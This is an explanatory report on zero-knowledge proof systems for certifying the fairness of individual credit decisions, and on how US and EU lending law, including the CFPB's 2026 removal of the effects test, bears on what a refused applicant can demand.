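FairProof is slow because it searches through regions. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, avoid the search with a system called PANDA. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and uses them to calculate a limit on how much the network's scores can change. The lender finds the lines outside the proof, then proves only that they are valid. For a neuron whose output follows an S-shaped curve, checking four points is enough to show that a line is valid, because the gap between the curve and the line can be smallest only at the two ends of the range or at the two points where the curve and the line have the same slope.

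PANDA took four to six minutes to prove one result for networks with 2.9 million parameters, and 10 to 14 seconds to check it. On FairProof's largest census network, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66 seconds on the same type of processor, but FairProof's proof was smaller, at 19 KB compared with 4 MB. On a network with 20 hidden neurons that reads handwritten digits, FairProof produced no proof in five attempts. Four ran for more than an hour, and the other needed more than 512 GB of memory.

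PANDA is not ready for a lender to use. The code that Zhong and colleagues tested does not hide the weights, although they expect hiding them to make proving only slightly slower. PANDA also proves robustness, so to prove fairness a lender would have to repeat the proof for each value of the protected attribute and show that the decisions match.

Rounding is another problem, because these proofs work with whole numbers. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that rounding can never produce a false certificate. They tested PANDA only on results that the ordinary method had certified. PANDA confirmed all of them, but these tests couldn't reveal a false certificate. They report that Azkaban, another system from 2026, handles rounding rigorously but is slower and produces larger proofs.

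Group proofs have become faster too. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, needed 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. They don't run the model on any applicants. Instead, they calculate a limit on the gap between the groups' average predictions from the weights and some summary statistics. For logistic regression, the limit is

0.25 × |w·δ| + 0.5 × (|w|·Δ)

where w is the list of weights, δ is the difference between the groups' averages for each input, and Δ is the furthest that anyone is from their group's average.

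This limit can be very loose. For example, suppose a logistic regression uses the toy scorecard's weights, 0.6 for income and −0.8 for debt. If the groups' average incomes differ by 0.5, their average debts are equal, and nobody is more than 2 from their group's average on either input, the limit is 0.075 + 1.4 = 1.475, which is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that the limit closely tracks the measured fairness of models, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

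Uddin, Orpita and colleagues built a prototype for US bank examiners and tested it on mortgage applications from 2022 (*ZK-SR117*, 2026). The prototype proved the gap in approval rates for 32,768 applications in 32 batches, each taking less than four seconds. They list nine requirements from supervisors' guidance on models, but so far they can prove only two, the approval gap and calibration.

Uddin and colleagues say the main alternative in industry is secure hardware. The bank runs its model inside a protected part of a processor, which produces evidence that the agreed program ran. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the examiner has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections. None of these papers describes a lender that gives real applicants a zero-knowledge proof.

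### What the applicant still can't check

A proof can be valid even if the applicant's file is wrong, for example because her bank hasn't reported her credit limits. Uddin and colleagues had a similar problem when a placeholder code in the mortgage data distorted the fairness gap they were trying to prove.

To check the proof, the applicant also needs the exact file that the lender used. FairProof assumes she supplies it, but much of a loan file comes from a credit bureau, so the lender would have to show her every input. Seeing the inputs might help her more than the proof, because she could spot a mistake. The next section covers what the law entitles her to see. The proof also doesn't cover anything that happens after the model runs, such as a loan officer overriding its decision.

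FairProof's similarity metric ignores the protected attribute and gives every other input equal weight, so it doesn't account for proxies such as postcode. A model without race and sex among its inputs meets the attribute-flip condition automatically. An applicant who knows the list of inputs therefore needs only a proof that the committed model scored her, which takes far less computation than the search. She could still use the search to learn how far she was from a different decision.

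Applicants can also use that distance to learn about the model. On the toy scorecard without its race term, three applicants who compared their files and certificates could usually work out exactly where the cut-off line runs. A lender with a simple model might therefore refuse to give precise distances, though it could round them down.

A traditional scorecard is otherwise the easiest case. Its decision boundary is a single flat surface, so the lender would need to calculate only one distance for each value of the protected attribute, with no search. Boosted trees are harder because FairProof and PANDA work only on neural networks, and Uddin and colleagues found that their software couldn't represent boosted trees without custom work.

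## What can a refused applicant demand, and would a per-decision guarantee help?

An applicant refused by a US lender can demand the main reasons for the refusal, but she can't require the lender to show her the model or prove that it would have made the same decision if she were of another race or sex. Applicants in the European Union have somewhat wider rights, but they have no right to such a proof either.

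### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction. The 1974 act covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance in 1976. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

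A lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just write that she missed the minimum score. An applicant who accepts a loan on worse terms than she asked for has no right to reasons under ECOA, because the law doesn't treat that as a refusal.

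The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to pick the reasons for a refusal from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then names the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

The two methods can give different answers. On the toy scorecard without its race term, an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5 scores 0.20, below the cut-off of 0.25. Suppose people who only just pass have an average income of 1.2 and average debt of 0.55.

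| | Points for income | Points for debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average of people who just passed | 0.72 | −0.44 | 0.28 |
| Average of all applicants | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is short on income but slightly better on debt, so the lender would cite her income as the reason for refusal. Compared with all applicants, she is well ahead on income but behind on debt, so it would cite her debt. Both notices would be lawful, though she would probably respond to them differently.

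If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell her which bureau supplied the report, what credit score it used and which factors hurt that score most. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes, such as the missing credit limits in the FDIC's example. But she would need the exact list of inputs that went into the lender's own model to check a FairProof certificate, and she has no general right to that list.

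### Are complex models an excuse?

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to newer models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* explains that these lenders still had to give specific reasons. A lender therefore couldn't lawfully rely on its model's refusals if it couldn't explain them.

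The other, Circular 2023-03, dealt with the CFPB's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal. Under the circular, a lender could not tick the nearest item on the list if its real reason was something else. For example, "purchasing history" was too vague if the lender had cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its online list *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but left the section on refusal notices unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). A lender that uses a neural network must therefore give refused applicants reasons as specific as those required of a lender that uses a scorecard.

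Applicants have lost the regulator's clear statement that complexity is no excuse. NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, though a judge doesn't have to follow them.

### The CFPB removes the effects test

Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A neutral rule that disadvantaged a protected group could be illegal, whatever the lender intended, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet equally well with less unequal effects. The earlier model that used postcode would have been easy to challenge, because postcode had nothing to do with repayment.

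The CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Most of the reasons in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concern the wording of ECOA. When the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, it gave central importance to a phrase about results, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other protected attributes, and the CFPB takes this to concern the lender's motive.

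The Federal Reserve based the effects test on congressional committee reports. A 1976 Senate report states that courts and agencies are "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB answers that the text of the law counts for more than a report about it.

The Bureau also argues that the test could defeat ECOA's purpose. A lender that fears a lawsuit over unequal outcomes may start to consider race to even them out, which the Bureau thinks could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It adds that the test may burden developers of AI models that could expand access to credit. An April 2025 executive order had already directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

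### Is the Bureau right about the statute?

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Some opponents pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. Congress chose the same words for ECOA three years later. Opponents also noted that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional" when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the clause may distinguish only degrees of intent, such as recklessness and deliberate purpose.

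The critics' best evidence is a different section of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" in home loans because of race and has no phrase about results. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in 2015 that this section also covers disparate impact. The Bureau answers that an exemption for property appraisers in the same section would make no sense if only intent mattered, and that ECOA contains nothing similar. But Congress added the exemption well after it passed the section, as the Bureau concedes in a footnote, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

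Congress re-enacted the whole of ECOA in 1976, the year of the Senate report. This weakens the objection, made by some supporters of the rule, that the committee reports came two years after Congress wrote the Act's key words.

The Bureau is more convincing when it says that courts have barely examined whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Two federal appeals courts assumed that it does, and two others concluded that it does but said little about the statute's text. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's guide for lenders, warns that courts may not accept the Bureau's view.

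Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contradicts the statute and exceeds the Bureau's powers, and that the Bureau's acting director did not validly hold the post. NCLC notes that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. If either court strikes down the rule, the effects test could return.

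### What lenders still may not do

ECOA still forbids intentional discrimination, including discrimination through a proxy. But under the new commentary, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of a protected attribute.

A lender therefore breaks the law if it chooses postcode to keep out Black customers, but on the CFPB's reading it probably doesn't if its software picks postcode because postcode helps to predict past approvals. The law is less clear if the lender later discovers the effect on Black customers and keeps the model anyway. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistical gaps alone can't prove intent, but it left that question to the courts.

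The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders favour disadvantaged groups under certain conditions. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. This closes the most obvious legal route for a bank that wants to correct minority applicants' scores for past discrimination, as the lender in the earlier example did by adding 0.18.

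The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, took the same position in August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* announced that the agency would stop bringing disparate-impact claims but continue to pursue intentional discrimination. One of the FTC's objections is that investigators often guess people's race from surnames and addresses, with high error rates for minorities. But Greenwald and colleagues found that those errors can make racial gaps look smaller than they are.

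Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A 2015 Supreme Court decision protects those claims, even though the US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them. Someone refused a credit card, car loan or personal loan may have to rely on state law.

Some states are extending their laws. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will forbid lending criteria with discriminatory effects unless they are necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest that no other practice could serve, according to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026). The Greenlining Institute's *Governor Newsom Must Sign AB 801 to Strengthen Fair Lending Enforcement* reports that California's legislature has passed AB 801 and sent it to the governor. The June version of the bill would require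 a state regulator to examine banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders for discrimination at least every four years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026).

Massachusetts has used its consumer law against an automated lender. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state attorney general. She alleged that one of its models penalised applicants from colleges whose former students often defaulted, and so put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary human decisions and had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. The company agreed to test its models for unfair outcomes and report to the state.

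### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. A lender may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or if the applicant has explicitly consented. She can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to review it. ECOA gives her no comparable right to human review.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. Under that interpretation, an applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because the bureau would deny having decided anything and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

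In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to know which of their data the company used and how, in a form they can understand, so a complicated formula is not enough. The company might satisfy the duty by showing how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure when he challenged his COMPAS score.

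The EU's AI Act treats models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to check the training data for bias, make the models keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. Lenders will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a model. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027. They concern the model as a whole, so a lender could meet all of them without proving anything about an individual refusal.

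### What would a guarantee add?

The applicant who scored 0.20 could get several kinds of help, and each would answer a different question.

| | What she learns or gains | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Her income or her debt counted most against her | Whether the lender would have overlooked the same debt in someone else |
| Advice on what to change | An income 0.083 higher or a debt 0.063 lower would have been enough | Whether it is fair to ask this of her |
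| Human review | A new decision, perhaps using facts that aren't in her file | Whether the reviewer treats everyone alike |
| Group audit | How lenders treat people like her on average | Whether anything went wrong in her case |
| Attribute-flip certificate | The model would have refused her in either group | Whether it gave income and debt the right weights |

The best argument for the certificate is that it would make the lender easier to hold to account. A statement of reasons is hard to challenge. If the lender cites an applicant's debt, she can show that it got the amount wrong. But to show that it would have approved a man with the same debt, she would need the model or other people's files, which she would normally have to sue to get. ECOA limits punitive damages in an individual case to $10,000, so few lawyers will take on a large investigation for one client.

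A certificate is a specific claim, which could be false, that this model would have refused the applicant whatever her race, given the rest of her file. If it comes with a zero-knowledge proof, she can have the claim checked without a lawsuit. If the check fails or her file contains an error, she would have a specific complaint. Most applicants won't check a proof themselves, so this would work best if a regulator or consumer group did it for them.

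The certificate would also show who is responsible. Lenders often buy scores and models from other companies, and the SCHUFA case shows how easily each company can say the other is responsible. With a certificate, the lender commits itself to one model and vouches for the decision. If the lender used a different model, it has made a false statement, whoever built the software.

The certificate is also a record from the time of the decision. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months, but the applicant has five years to sue. By then the lender may have retrained its model many times and deleted the version that refused her. A FairProof proof is a small file, so she could keep a copy. To check it years later, she would also need the lender's dated public commitment and the inputs the lender used.

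The certificate would not replace group audits or human review. A group audit can reveal a proxy such as postcode, which the certificate would miss. A human reviewer can consider information the model was not given, such as a hospital stay that explains some late payments.

A search for the nearest file with a different decision can provide both a certificate and advice on what to change. The Austrian ruling already points European lenders towards such advice. The advice is most useful when the applicant can act on it. Learning that she should earn more won't help her much if discrimination at work has kept her pay low.

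### Does the certificate match the law?

The attribute-flip condition resembles the ban on disparate treatment, since both depend on whether a protected attribute affected the decision. But they lead to different results in several cases.

| What the lender does | Does she get a certificate? | Is it legal under ECOA, as the CFPB reads it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race, which changes her decision | No | No |
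| Uses race, but would refuse her either way | Yes | No |
| Picks postcode in order to exclude her group | Yes | No |
| Uses postcode only because it predicts past approvals | Yes | Probably |
| Uses age in a statistically sound scorecard | Perhaps not | Yes, if it doesn't count against people aged 62 or over |

The second row matters for loan prices as well as refusals. On the original toy scorecard, a minority applicant far above the cut-off gets a certificate, but a lender that sets interest rates by score would still charge her more than a majority applicant. To rule this out, the lender would have to certify the rate as well, or prove that the model never uses race.

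The third and fourth rows could describe the same model. They differ in what the lender intended, and the evidence for that is in its emails and meeting notes, which no analysis of the model can replace. Dated commitments could still help an investigator establish which model the lender was using when its staff learned of a problem.

The condition is of very little use in a disparate-impact case, because a proof about a single file can't show how a rule affects different groups, whether the lender needs it, or whether a less harmful rule would serve the lender as well. If Earnest's model worked as the attorney general alleged, changing only an applicant's recorded race would not have changed its penalty for certain colleges. A broader similarity metric could have caught the penalty, but only if a regulator or court had decided that the choice of college shouldn't count.

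The CFPB's rule has brought federal lending law closer to what an attribute-flip certificate proves. That makes the certificate more useful as evidence that a lender has followed the law, but it doesn't help people who object that the law now covers too little. It also adds little for a conventional model without race or sex among its inputs, because such a model always passes. The certificate would be more informative for a language model that reads an applicant's documents, where her name could affect the decision, but the proof systems described earlier can't yet handle such models.

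### Could certificates shield lenders?

A lender could choose the easiest condition to meet, attach a certificate to every refusal and use it to discourage complaints. An applicant or a judge who reads that a refusal is "mathematically proved fair" may not realise that the proof leaves out the applicant's postcode. A regulator with too few staff might accept certificates instead of doing its own audits. And because federal claims now depend on intent, a lender could present thousands of valid certificates as a sign of good faith.

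The lender deserves some of this protection. If race made no difference to a refusal, the lender should be able to show it, and the applicant can then look for other mistakes. The danger is in treating a certificate as proof of more than it shows. A law could require the lender to describe the certified condition in plain words, and could let a regulator choose the protected attributes and the similarity metric. It could also bar lenders from using a certificate as a defence against claims about proxies, disparate impact or wrong data. The applicant would still receive reasons for the refusal, and regulators would still compare groups.

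These limits would leave lenders with little incentive to volunteer. To encourage lenders to test themselves, ECOA keeps the results of some tests out of court if the lender corrects the problems it finds. But Regulation B restricts this protection to tests that produce new information, such as sending in pairs of test applicants. A check that uses only existing loan files probably doesn't qualify, so a lender that tried and failed to get a certificate could be creating evidence against itself. In a voluntary system, certificates would come mostly from lenders that already knew they would pass.

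A legislature could instead require the lender to run the check whenever a refused applicant asks, and to tell her the result even if the check fails. For the attribute-flip condition on her exact file, a failure would mean that changing her race or sex in the file reverses the refusal. For a certificate that also covers nearby files, a failure might only mean that the method was too weak to find a proof, so the lender would have to tell her whether it had found a reversal or only failed to find a proof.
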